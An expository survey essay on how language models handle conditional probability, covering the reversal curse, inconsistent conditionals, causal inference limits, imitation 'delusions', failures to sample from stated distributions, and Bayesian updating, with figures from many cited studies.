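The denominator has four terms here, but it would have about 10^47 if the unknown were a passage of ten tokens. Skipping a variable t also requires a sum, since P(R | S) = Σ_t P(t | S) P(R | S, t). Predicting a sentence from one a page earlier therefore means summing over every page that could come between them.

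Sampling can replace the sums. To skip a variable, one can have the model write the middle part many times and record how each version ends. To reverse a conditional, one can have it write many whole lines and keep only those that end in success. If the condition is rare, this discards nearly every line.

Some doctors report the size of the stone before the result, while others write the result first and explain it by the size of the stone. A model trained on both kinds of report learns both directions, but it learns each as later text given earlier text, and the training loss doesn't penalize disagreement between them. Even if the model fits both kinds perfectly, the two conditional distributions may be inconsistent under Bayes' rule, because the doctors who put the result first may be writing about different patients. A question is also earlier text, so after "What share of the successes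 had small stones?", the model learns the distribution of what people write next, which is often, though not always, the right number.

### The reversal curse

When a fact appears in only one order in training, a language model learns little about the reverse order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when they prompted a model with the description, the correct name was no more likely to follow than a random one.

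Suppose there are 1,000 equally common names, and a model gives a description a probability of 90% after the right name and 0.01% after each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the right name given the description is 0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.0001), or about 90%. If the model instead treats all the names alike when given the description, it assigns the right name a probability of 0.1%, which is inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

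The training penalty explains the failure. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a sentence of the form "A is B" directly reinforces only the prediction of B from A. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency of a few words to be very common and most to be rare. A rare fact may never appear in both orders. They propose training on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact.

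Other training objectives also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama, a next-token model, scored 0%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained next-token models on data that stated most facts in both directions, so a model could learn that the relations reverse, and left out the reverse only for the test facts. These models still scored close to 0%. Models trained to predict masked words from the text on both sides scored between 60% and 100% on three benchmarks, but their scores fell to 0% on all three when the masks never covered the name that the test would ask for.

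The successful models seem to store P(A | B) and P(B | A) as two separate entries that each need their own training, rather than as one fact usable in either direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal activations for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart. A linear classifier couldn't distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the steps between that fact and certain others, although a more complicated link remains possible.

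Models can reverse a fact given in the prompt much more easily than one stored in their weights. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on invented families and jobs. After training on 10,000 sets of related people, each described in ten differently worded paragraphs, the models could complete "A is the father of B. B is the son of" with the right name 95% of the time for people who had never appeared in training, compared with 13.5% when each set had only one paragraph. The models had learned how "father" and "son" relate, but they did much worse when they had to recall a memorised fact in the opposite order. A model that reasons before answering could avoid this problem by writing down a candidate's name and then recalling the facts about that person, provided it generates the right name.

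### Building a joint distribution from conditionals

Even if a model gives a probability for every variable given all the others, those probabilities may not fit any joint distribution. Suppose a model puts the chance of fever among a clinic's patients at 90% with a cough and 50% without. A cough then multiplies the odds of a fever by 9. In any joint distribution, a fever must multiply the odds of a cough by the same factor. If the model puts the chance of a cough at 80% with a fever and 50% without, that factor is 4, and no joint distribution fits all four numbers.

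Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, found signs of such clashes in BERT, an early masked-word model from Google. For pairs of missing words, they computed the joint distribution whose conditionals were closest to BERT's in KL divergence. That distribution's conditionals predicted a missing word slightly better than BERT's own on one of two text collections and slightly worse on the other.

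Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, draw samples from a joint distribution without computing it. Their method adapts Gibbs sampling, a standard technique in statistics:

1. Let the model fill in a value for every variable.
2. Pick one variable at random and erase its value.
3. List the others in random order and have the model sample a new value for the erased one.
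4. Go back to step 2, and collect samples after the influence of the starting values has faded.

The samples would converge to a single joint distribution if the model's conditionals all came from it, but if the conditionals are inconsistent, the samples converge to a compromise between them. In the clinic example, under this compromise, a cough multiplies the odds of a fever by about 5.9, and the chance of fever given a cough is 88%.

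The compromise reached by Gibbs sampling can be more accurate than the model's first answers. Choi and colleagues had OLMo 3 32B, an open model, judge claims as true or false in groups of 64. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it judged 61% of claims correctly when taking them one by one, 71% when going through them once in random order, and 78% with Gibbs sampling. For proposed answers to maths problems, the figures were 60%, 80% and 87%. These scores measure the accuracy of the answers, so they are weaker evidence about the accuracy of the joint distribution.

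Another experiment tests the joint distribution more directly. Choi and colleagues took four published networks of 5 to 15 variables and had Llama 3.1 8B write invented records from descriptions of the variables. A program that learns graphs from data came closer to the published networks when it started from these records than when it had no prior information. The model's conditionals evidently contain information about which variables are related. But the program gives the same score to any two graphs that imply the same conditional independencies, so even perfect records would not determine the direction of some arrows.

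### Two worlds with the same records

An example with two variables, X and Y, shows why. Let U be a hidden fair coin that comes up 0 or 1, and consider two worlds. In the first, X = U and Y = X, so Y copies X. In the second, X = U and Y = U, so both copy the coin.

| | X = Y = 0 | X = Y = 1 | P(Y = 1 \| X = 1) | P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies X | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Both copy U | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

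The two worlds have the same joint distribution, so we can't distinguish them from records alone, however many we have. If somebody sets X to 1, Y also becomes 1 in the first world, but in the second Y still depends on a coin that setting X doesn't affect.

The records do narrow the answer down. X would have been 1 without intervention in half of all cases, and Y was 1 in all of them. The records don't show what Y would have been in the other half if X had been set to 1. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must therefore lie between 0.5 and 1, and the two worlds give the two ends of that range. The same reasoning applied to the kidney table, with no assumptions about the graph, puts the success rate between 39% and 89% if everyone had treatment A, and between 41% and 91% if everyone had treatment B. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so a surgeon can't use them to choose between the treatments.

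Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2020 that the coin example is typical. In Pearl's hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining, a higher level collapses to a lower one if every structural causal model that matches the true model on the lower level also matches it on the higher. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that collapse almost never happens. The causal models for which it does have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution over all of them has probability zero of being one.

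Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, extended the theorem to neural networks. They define a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks fed with uniform random noise. Such a model can reproduce all three levels of any causal model that has no cycles and whose variables take finitely many values, but the theorem still applies to it. A large enough network can represent either coin world, and training it to match the records perfectly does not determine which one it will represent. Assumptions about causal structure can determine this. Given the causal graph, their algorithm works out whether the data determine an effect and, if so, estimates it. For the coins, it would be enough to know that X affects Y and that they share no hidden cause.

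### Causal facts in text

Language models nevertheless answer many causal questions correctly. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) explains this by a "loop hole" in the theorem. A model would need causal assumptions to infer from temperature readings that altitude affects temperature, but it can learn this without them from an encyclopaedia, because somebody has already made the inference and written it down.

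"Causal Parrots" defines a meta SCM (structural causal model), a causal model whose variables hold causal facts about another model. In the paper's example, a country's wealth drives both its chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. A second model has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph of the first. Anyone who observes that value sees no arrow from chocolate to laureates and can conclude that P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) is just P(many laureates). Observing the second model is therefore enough to answer a question about intervening in the first.

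Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the causal fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training penalty. If so, models are "causal parrots", which recite causal knowledge without being able to infer it. The conjecture remains unproved. A proof would have to identify how the causal facts got into the training text and show that repeating them minimises the penalty. Zečević and colleagues consider this close to infeasible.

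Some of their own results fit the thesis poorly. Without worked examples, GPT-4 correctly answered all six of their questions about causal chains between invented things such as "quabs" and "blaongs", and no training document could have stated those facts. One can reply that the model had read the general rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. But if applying a general rule to new cases counts as recitation, so does much human reasoning, and the thesis no longer predicts much about where models will fail.

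*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) disputes the premise that training text is observational data. The results of a drug trial are still results of an intervention when someone only reads about them. Papers and debugging logs describe people changing things and seeing what happens, often with an explanation. A model could learn from such text both what earlier experiments found and how to experiment, and the method would also work on systems that nobody has written about.

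One experiment tested this with an agent that learned only by imitating records of an expert. Each episode had five variables connected by a new causal graph. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effects, then used the results to make a target variable as large as possible. Variable D never affected variable E in the training records, even indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test episodes. The agent still did its own experiments, found the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the optimal ones than those of simpler strategies based on correlations. In another version with ten variables, the agent also experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen the expert test.

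Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained purely on next-token prediction, on a text game. The model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two of these properties, and in the test the answer was the third. Chinchilla succeeded only when the examples included explanations and reasoning. The games were tiny compared with real research, and follow-up tests on the five-variable task showed that the agent had to intervene at test time rather than only observe. Even so, an agent that intervenes can solve the coin problem by setting X at random ten times and checking whether Y matches it. If both variables normally just copy U, the probability that Y matches X all ten times is 1 in 1,024.

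### How far the theorem reaches

For a language model, the theorem applies to the process that generates documents. A perfect fit to hospital files does not determine what would happen if somebody overrode a doctor's choice and gave treatment A. When a prompt contains "treatment A", the model predicts what follows those words in files where a doctor made the choice, so typing them is not equivalent to intervening. If the files list the treatment before the result, the model predicts success with a probability of 78%, the misleading raw rate.

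Documents can report experiments, which is consistent with the theorem. If the coin records also included the true sentence "We set X by hand 100 times, and Y matched it every time," a learner that took the sentence at face value could answer the causal question. But it would have to assume that the sentence can be taken at face value, and no number of coin records could confirm that. Text also contains false causal claims, and a model trained on it learns those as well.

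A model can still answer a causal question correctly even though the theorem rules out a guarantee. Both coin worlds fit the records, and the theorem doesn't determine which answer a trained model will give. A model that always assumes that earlier variables cause later ones will be right about the first world and wrong about the second. Only tests can show whether the assumptions a model has picked up from text suit a particular problem. Reading helps in the kidney case, because medical writing makes clear that surgeons consider stone size when choosing an operation. The theorem applies in full when there is only a table of unlabelled columns, with no description of where the data came from and no chance to experiment, and human statisticians face the same limit.

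*The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that training a model to predict steers it away from causal structure and that the problem is worse in larger models. The proof concerns a different kind of training, in which a model compresses the state of a system into one number and predicts that number's next value. Such a model can lower its error by using a number that is easy to predict, so if the surroundings change more slowly than the system, it will track the surroundings. A next-token model can't lower its error this way, because it is penalized on every token in the text, including the unpredictable ones. Liu extends the conclusion to language models by analogy, so the theorem doesn't strengthen the case against them.

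### A model's own output as evidence

When a model writes or acts, its output becomes part of the text it conditions on. In the earlier example where both variables copy U, an expert looks at the hidden coin and records its value as X, and then someone uncovers the coin and records its value as Y. A model trained on these records correctly learns that Y always equals X. If the model takes the expert's place, it can't see the coin, so it writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it writes 1, it then predicts with certainty that the coin will show 1, although the true probability is 0.5.

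Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such errors delusions. They arise because the expert's choice was evidence about U and the model's own choice is not. If θ is what the expert knew, a the action and o the outcome, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The first is right for watching an expert. For the model's own actions, the factor P(a | θ) has to go.

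Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating the expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. That should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%. Every further play of machine 3 multiplies its odds against any given rival by 6, while a loss only divides them by 3, so the model grows more confident in machine 3 even if it loses every time. In one simulated run, the model never tried the best machine. It played one wrong machine 19 times and another once, and won five times. Two of the three runs in which the model treated its choices as the expert's settled mostly on a wrong machine. All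 three runs in which it did not count its own choices as evidence ended up mostly playing the best one.

The same thing could happen in writing. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so in training text the name is good evidence. The model may treat its own guess as equally good evidence and build on it. According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), such delusions should be large if most of the information about the hidden variable comes from the expert's decisions, and small if most comes from how the environment responds.

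This also explains why imitation worked for Lampinen and colleagues. Their expert started each episode by testing every variable in turn, a routine that didn't depend on the hidden graph. By the time the expert's choices did depend on the graph, the imitator could see the test results.

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy they call counterfactual teaching. During training, the model takes its own action and the episode continues from there. The expert, who can see the hidden variable, then shows what they would have done, and the model is penalized according to the probability it had given that action. Because the model's own actions no longer carry information about the hidden variable, it learns not to infer anything about the variable from them. The method needs an expert who can respond during training. With a fixed collection of documents, the model's action will often differ from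 the recorded one, and the record doesn't contain what would have happened next. Splicing in another record that starts with the model's action doesn't work, because the hidden variable may have been different in that record. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) later found the effect in small systems when they trained imitators on continuous control tasks in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. Imitators trained only on an expert's records tended to repeat their own past actions, and they did worse with access to the history than without it. Training on their own behaviour let them recover from early mistakes.

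Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion in a three-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on games in which experts open a padlock by flipping switches. The last five digits of the code changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The model's predictions that the lock was open differed from the truth by a KL divergence of 1.39, the same as being certain of an event that happens a quarter of the time. After further training on the model's own games, with failures marked as failures, the divergence fell to 0.18. The model solved about as many padlocks as before (17%, up from 16%), but it predicted much more accurately whether it had succeeded.

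Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error that arises when a model is asked for an action associated with success. In a card game, a player makes three choices between diamonds and hearts. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with diamonds win only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winners started with hearts. A model trained on these games and told to continue a winning one will therefore prefer hearts. This correctly predicts what the winners in the data did, but it is a poor strategy for a player who can stick to diamonds and win every time. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own successful games leads to the best strategy in the limit, if the model initially gives every action some probability.

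These experiments don't show how strong either effect is in current chatbots, and Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to future work. Developers commonly train chatbots on their own outputs with reinforcement learning, which should weaken both effects. This training should work best where the reward exposes wrong guesses, as it can in mathematics and programming. To measure what remains of the effects, one could insert the same unsupported claim into a conversation as either the model's own earlier guess, which isn't evidence, or a statement by a user who would know, which is, and compare how confidently the model builds on it in each case.

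## Experiments on estimating and sampling distributions given in the prompt

When the prompt contains the data, a model can work out a conditional distribution by arithmetic, without having learned anything about kidney stones or families in training. Small models often get conditional probabilities wrong, although a larger model, a worked example or code largely fixes this. But even much stronger models still fail at drawing random values from a distribution.

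### Sixty samples in a table

Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, gave six models counts from invented distributions. One of their prompts describes 60 samples of three variables, with one line for each combination of values. Arranged as a grid, with totals that the models did not get, the counts are:

| | Z = E | Z = F | Z = G | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = A, Y = C | 5 | 7 | 3 | 15 |
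| X = A, Y = D | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| X = B, Y = C | 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| X = B, Y = D | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| All | 24 | 20 | 16 | 60 |

In some prompts, the model had to find the mode of the joint distribution (the most common combination, here A, D, E), estimate the probability of every combination, or write out 84 new samples. In others, it had to do the same for a conditional distribution, such as P(X | Z = E). To calculate P(X | Z = E), a model has to pick out the four counts in the first column, add them up separately for A (15) and B (9), and divide each sum by the column total of 24, which gives 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B.

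A model that uses the right counts but doesn't renormalise will divide them by 60 and get 25% and 15%. A model that conditions the wrong way round will divide the same count of 15 by the 30 samples that have X = A and get 50%.

The model's answer is compared with the frequency in the prompt, so the sampling error that makes conditionals hard to estimate from real data doesn't count against it. (With 24 samples in the column, the standard error of the 62.5% is about 10 points.) The model still has to count if the prompt lists raw samples, select and renormalise if the question is conditional, and draw at random if it has to produce new samples.

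### Selecting and renormalising

The largest tables had 54 combinations of four variables and 270 samples. The prompts banned code but let the models write out their working. For each task, a model answered 100 prompts, and its average total variation distance from the correct distribution was:

| Model | Joint | Conditional | Conditional, after a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.198 | 0.082 |
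| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.006 | 0.177 | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0004 | 0.084 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0001 | 0.084 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.0003 |

Estimating the joint distribution only requires dividing 54 counts by 270, and every model did that almost perfectly. To estimate a conditional distribution, the model has to find the 18 or 27 lines that meet the condition and add up their counts in groups. Llama 3.1 8B put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong values.

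The last column shows the results when the prompt also contained a 12-combination problem with a step-by-step solution. The error of Llama 3.3 70B fell by a factor of about 20. Evidently it could already do the additions and divisions, but it didn't reliably go through the steps without an example. The DeepSeek model, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a much larger one, hardly improved. Perhaps it was already going through the steps but making mistakes in them.

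Pournemat and colleagues conclude that conditional questions are harder in all their tasks, but their results for the mode don't support this. With 54 combinations, Llama 3.1 8B found the mode of the conditional distribution in 62% of prompts but the mode of the joint in only 21%. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini also did better on the conditional, while the other three models did slightly worse. The comparison isn't fair anyway, because the joint question has 54 possible answers and the conditional one only two or three. Guessing would get between a third and a half of the conditional questions right, so 62% is not very impressive. The probability estimates are better evidence that conditioning makes the questions harder.

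The names of the values also affected accuracy, though they should make no difference to the arithmetic. Another test of the joint mode used fruits, car brands, US states and so on as labels. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy varied widely between categories, while GPT-4.1-mini was nearly unaffected.

### Counting

Replacing the counts with the raw samples did far more damage. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy at finding the joint mode was:

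| | 12 combinations | 27 | 36 | 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Raw samples | 87% | 71% | 55% | 28% |
| Raw samples, with code | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The number of samples grew from 60 to 270 as the number of combinations increased, so Pournemat and colleagues ran a further test that kept the number of combinations at 12 and only added samples. Accuracy fell there too, even though more samples should improve an estimate.

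Letting the model write and run Python to do the counting solved the problem completely. But the experiments tested raw samples and code only on the joint mode, which involves no condition, so the result doesn't show how often a model with code would select the right rows for a conditional, or notice that it had computed P(Z | X) when the question was about P(X | Z).

### Many draws in one reply

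When asked to list new samples from the joint distribution, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini matched the target frequencies more closely than Python's random number generator did. This is a sign that the models weren't sampling, although Pournemat and colleagues call sampling a surprising strength. Independent draws miss their target frequencies by chance. For 84 draws from the small table above, the expected total variation distance is about 0.14, so lists that regularly come closer than that can't be random.

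In its answer, the DeepSeek model worked out how many times each combination should appear, planned to shuffle the list, noted that it couldn't, and wrote the combinations out in order. A standard check for this kind of ordering is the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is about 2 if successive values are unrelated and close to 0 if each one resembles the last. The six models scored between 0.002 and 0.64.

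All six models did badly when sampling from a conditional distribution of the invented tables, a task that requires both selecting the right rows and producing the draws. But on a small table of real mushroom data, four of the six came closer to the target distribution when sampling from the conditional than from the joint, so the difficulty seems to depend on the table.

A model can write a list with roughly the right frequencies even when its probabilities at each step are far from the target. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) recorded the next-token probabilities of eight models as they wrote lists of the digits 1 to 9. The target distribution was 20% for the digit 4 and 10% for each of the others. At each step, Qwen 2.5 7B put nearly all its probability on a single digit, but that digit kept changing. Its probabilities at each step were on average a total variation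 distance of 0.68 from the target, but its finished lists were only 0.11 away. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter open model, behaved more like a real sampler. Its probabilities at each step were closer to the target, at 0.22, but its lists were slightly further away than Qwen's, at 0.16.

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to sample from 15 distributions, including the uniform, normal and Poisson, giving 1,000 numbers in a single reply for each. A model passed on a distribution if a statistical test at the 1% level found no significant difference between its numbers and the target. GPT-4o did best, passing on six of the 15 distributions, and the median model passed on one.

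These tests ignore the order of the numbers, which can also fail to be random. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity*, Gu and colleagues found that lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro could repeat the same pattern every ten numbers. When they asked for one digit at a time and showed the model all its earlier digits, the overall frequencies were about right, but the model tended to avoid digits it had just used. Hu and colleagues describe the same tendency in models trained as assistants, whose most common random sequence contains no repeats.

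### One draw per request

An agent that assigns patients to treatments at random usually has to make one assignment at a time, in conversations that don't share a memory. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking for a single number from each distribution in 1,000 separate requests. Ten of the 11 models then failed on all 15 distributions. Llama 4 Scout passed on only one, a variable that should be 1 with a probability of 70% and otherwise 0.

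With 1,000 draws, a model would fail that test even if it answered 1 in 74% of them instead of 70%, so a pass rate of zero doesn't show how large the errors were. Most were much larger than four percentage points. On the same variable, seven models were off by about 0.3, the same error a model would make by answering 1 every time.

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues tested whether three models could sample from a conditional distribution. The models had to sample two normal variables, X and Y, with a correlation of 0.5, and the test looked at the values of Y in cases where X was positive. The error was measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance values must move to turn one distribution into the other. When the models wrote all their draws in one reply, all three passed the test for Y on its own but failed it for Y given X > 0. Sampling Y perfectly but ignoring X would give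 a distance of 0.40. GPT-4o scored 0.29, Gemma 3 27B 0.40 and Kimi K2 0.53, so two of the three did no better than a sampler that ignored X. With separate requests, Gemma's distance rose to 0.76, GPT-4o's barely changed and Kimi K2's fell to 0.29, so the paper's claim that separate requests made matters worse is clearly true only of Gemma.

### Describing without sampling

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time. Given three options at 50%, 30% and 20%, it chose the first in 98% of calls. The instruction clearly affected the model's choices, but the model used the probabilities to identify the best answer rather than to sample.

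GPT-4o then did five such tasks in two other ways. It either wrote a list of 20 samples in one reply or stated the probabilities, from which a program drew the samples. The average total variation distance was 0.03 for both, compared with 0.52 for single draws. Ten lists for the same task had almost the same order, so the lists were again constructed rather than sampled. When asked for a "list" of one sample, GPT-4o did as badly as it had with single draws.

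In these tasks, the prompt gave the model the distribution, so describing it required little more than copying. That is weak evidence that the model knows a distribution it can't sample from. A test on 100 survey questions is more convincing, because the prompt gave no figures. GPT-4o's direct estimates of how Americans had answered were 0.22 away from the real results on average. When the model instead answered each question in 100 calls, as a different described person each time, the pooled answers had an error of 0.46.

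A prompt that gives percentages and then says "choose A or B" can be read as a request for the better option. Gu and colleagues ran a test in which that reading makes little sense. The model guards four servers and can inspect one per request. The prompt says that an attacker is adapting to the model's choices, so it should pick each server with equal probability. An attacker who has watched the guard for a while will attack the server it inspects least. If the guard follows the instruction, the attack succeeds 75% of the time. Against 1,024 separate choices by Gemini 3 Flash, it would succeed 96.6% of the time, and against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 99.9%. The stronger models identified random inspection as the best policy but still almost never checked one of the servers.

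Jang and colleagues repeated the five tasks with five other recent models and counted a total variation distance above 0.20 as a failure. Single draws failed in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, while the distance for lists of 20 never exceeded 0.05. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, but GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, most often 73, which came up only 11% of the time.

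GPT-5.4 and the two later Gemini models are the most advanced in these experiments, so the strongest models of late 2026 were not tested. The table-reading errors of an 8-billion-parameter model are almost no evidence of how those models would perform, and GPT-4.1-mini already made very few such errors. The sampling failures are more likely to persist in the strongest models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Gemini 3 Flash on the servers.

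### Where the randomness gets lost

The sampling program supplies the randomness, so a model that assigned A a next-token probability of 0.7 would pass every test of this kind without access to its earlier answers.

GPT-4o's next-token probabilities are far from the requested distribution. When the prompt asked for 70% A and 30% B, Jang and colleagues found that the odds in favour of A were about 2.5 million to one. Without any instruction about probabilities, they were only about 665 to one, so asking for 30% B made B less likely. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

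Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, checked whether the sampling program could be causing the bias. He calculated the probability of each whole number directly instead of counting answers. For 17, he took the probability of the tokens that spell it, with and without a leading space, and multiplied it by the probability that the model then stops. Without that last step, the probability of "1" would include every number that begins with 1. A common setting that cuts off unlikely tokens moved the results only about 0.035 further from uniform, so nearly all of the bias was in the models' own probabilities.

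Most of the non-uniformity appeared after pretraining. Ansari compared 15 open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and all 15 became less uniform. For numbers from 1 to 30, Gemma 3 4B's total variation distance from the uniform distribution rose from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned model put nearly all its probability on 17. The base models chose multiples of ten about as often as other numbers, except at the ends of the range, while the tuned models almost never chose them.

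Jang and colleagues followed the change through the training of OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage. Its average error on five tasks rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training to imitate example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Additional training doesn't always increase the error, since a version of Qwen 2.5 with much more training on code sampled about as well as the original.

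Such comparisons have a weakness, because the base models, which don't follow instructions reliably, saw three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models saw none. Jang and colleagues therefore kept the prompt the same and varied how much of the weight change from instruction tuning they added to Qwen 2.5. The error was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.29 with half and 0.46 with all of it, so the difference in prompts is unlikely to explain the tuned models' higher error.

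Their explanation is that rewarding single answers favours repeating the best one, which suits a question with one right answer but prevents a model from simulating coin flips accurately. They didn't test this by changing the reward. The base models also sampled poorly, with an average error of around 0.2 in all three model families they compared.

Reasoning before answering helps less than one might expect, because the model still needs a source of random numbers. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write down a random number between 0 and 1 and then choose A if it was below 0.7. The numbers averaged 0.46 and never went above 0.65, so the model applied the rule correctly and still answered A in all 200 calls. On a task with five options, only 20% of its answers agreed with the number it had written. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3 and Gemini models failed even after long reasoning. With reasoning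 turned off, Qwen3 was even more predictable and answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

### Getting the randomness from elsewhere

Sampling is much easier for a model if the prompt supplies the random number. Take the 30 samples with X = A in the small table, where Z is E, F or G with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A model can assign E to numbers below 0.5, F to those from 0.5 to 0.8 and G to the rest. Choosing a value is then ordinary arithmetic with one right answer, so 0.64 gives F. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could turn supplied numbers into uniform digits well enough to pass a statistical test, and those with at least 8 billion could produce a normal distribution.

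Code also works if each run starts from a different seed. Gu and colleagues suggest giving agents a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls, so that the model doesn't have to handle seeds. Alternatively, the model can state the probabilities and a program can draw the sample, which reduced GPT-4o's error to 0.03. This works for a choice between A and B, but it is harder for a random city because someone would first have to list the cities.

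When a survey needs an answer from every simulated person, Jang and colleagues vary the order of the options and the wording of the question from call to call. This cut the error on the 100 questions from 0.46 to 0.36, but asking for the distribution directly gave an error of only 0.22.

Training can also reduce these errors. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on requests for one random number from a named distribution. They trained one version's next-token probabilities to match the target directly, and trained the other on many random draws as example answers. Both versions reduced the error on 12 kinds of distribution that were not in the training data, typically by a factor of two to four, and did about equally well.

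The improvement carried over to requests for random names, animals and cities, even though the models had trained only on numbers. The number of different first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose ten- to a hundredfold. However, some of the models got worse at arithmetic reasoning, which is a drawback when a model also has to work out the right conditional distribution before it can sample from it.

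## Experiments on updating probabilities as evidence arrives

Bayes' rule determines how far each new piece of evidence should change a probability. Language models that answer at once usually change their probabilities by the wrong amount. Models that reason first can get almost exactly the right answer if the prompt contains every number they need, and code helps when the arithmetic is too hard. It is less clear how well models update when they have to supply the numbers themselves.

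### A positive mammogram

*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, an article about interpreting medical tests, uses the example of a woman with a positive mammogram. Suppose 1% of women have breast cancer, the test detects 90% of cancers, and 9% of women without cancer also test positive. Then

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 9%

Counting people makes the result easier to see. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. About 89 of the other 990 also test positive, so only 9 of the 98 positive results come from women with cancer. Studies have repeatedly found that most physicians don't know how to do this calculation.

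Two different mistakes lead to answers of around 90%. One is base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how rare the disease is. Treating cancer and no cancer as equally likely beforehand gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.09), or 91%. The other is reversing the conditional, which means answering with P(positive | cancer), or 90%. These answers are so close that it is hard to tell which mistake somebody has made. An example in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* separates them better. A patient has a 5% chance of a broken wrist bone, and a scan detects 85% of such fractures but is also positive for 25% of patients without one. After a positive scan, the right answer is 15%, ignoring the base rate gives 77%, and reversing the conditional gives 85%. Many of the surgeons in that study neglected base rates to some degree.

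When there are several pieces of evidence, it is simpler to work with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | cancer) / P(evidence | no cancer)

A positive mammogram is ten times as likely with cancer as without, so it raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 10:99. A second positive result would raise them to 100:99, a probability of just over 50%, but only if the two results are independent given whether the woman has cancer. A harmless cyst that causes one false alarm will probably cause another, so the second result should change the probability much less.

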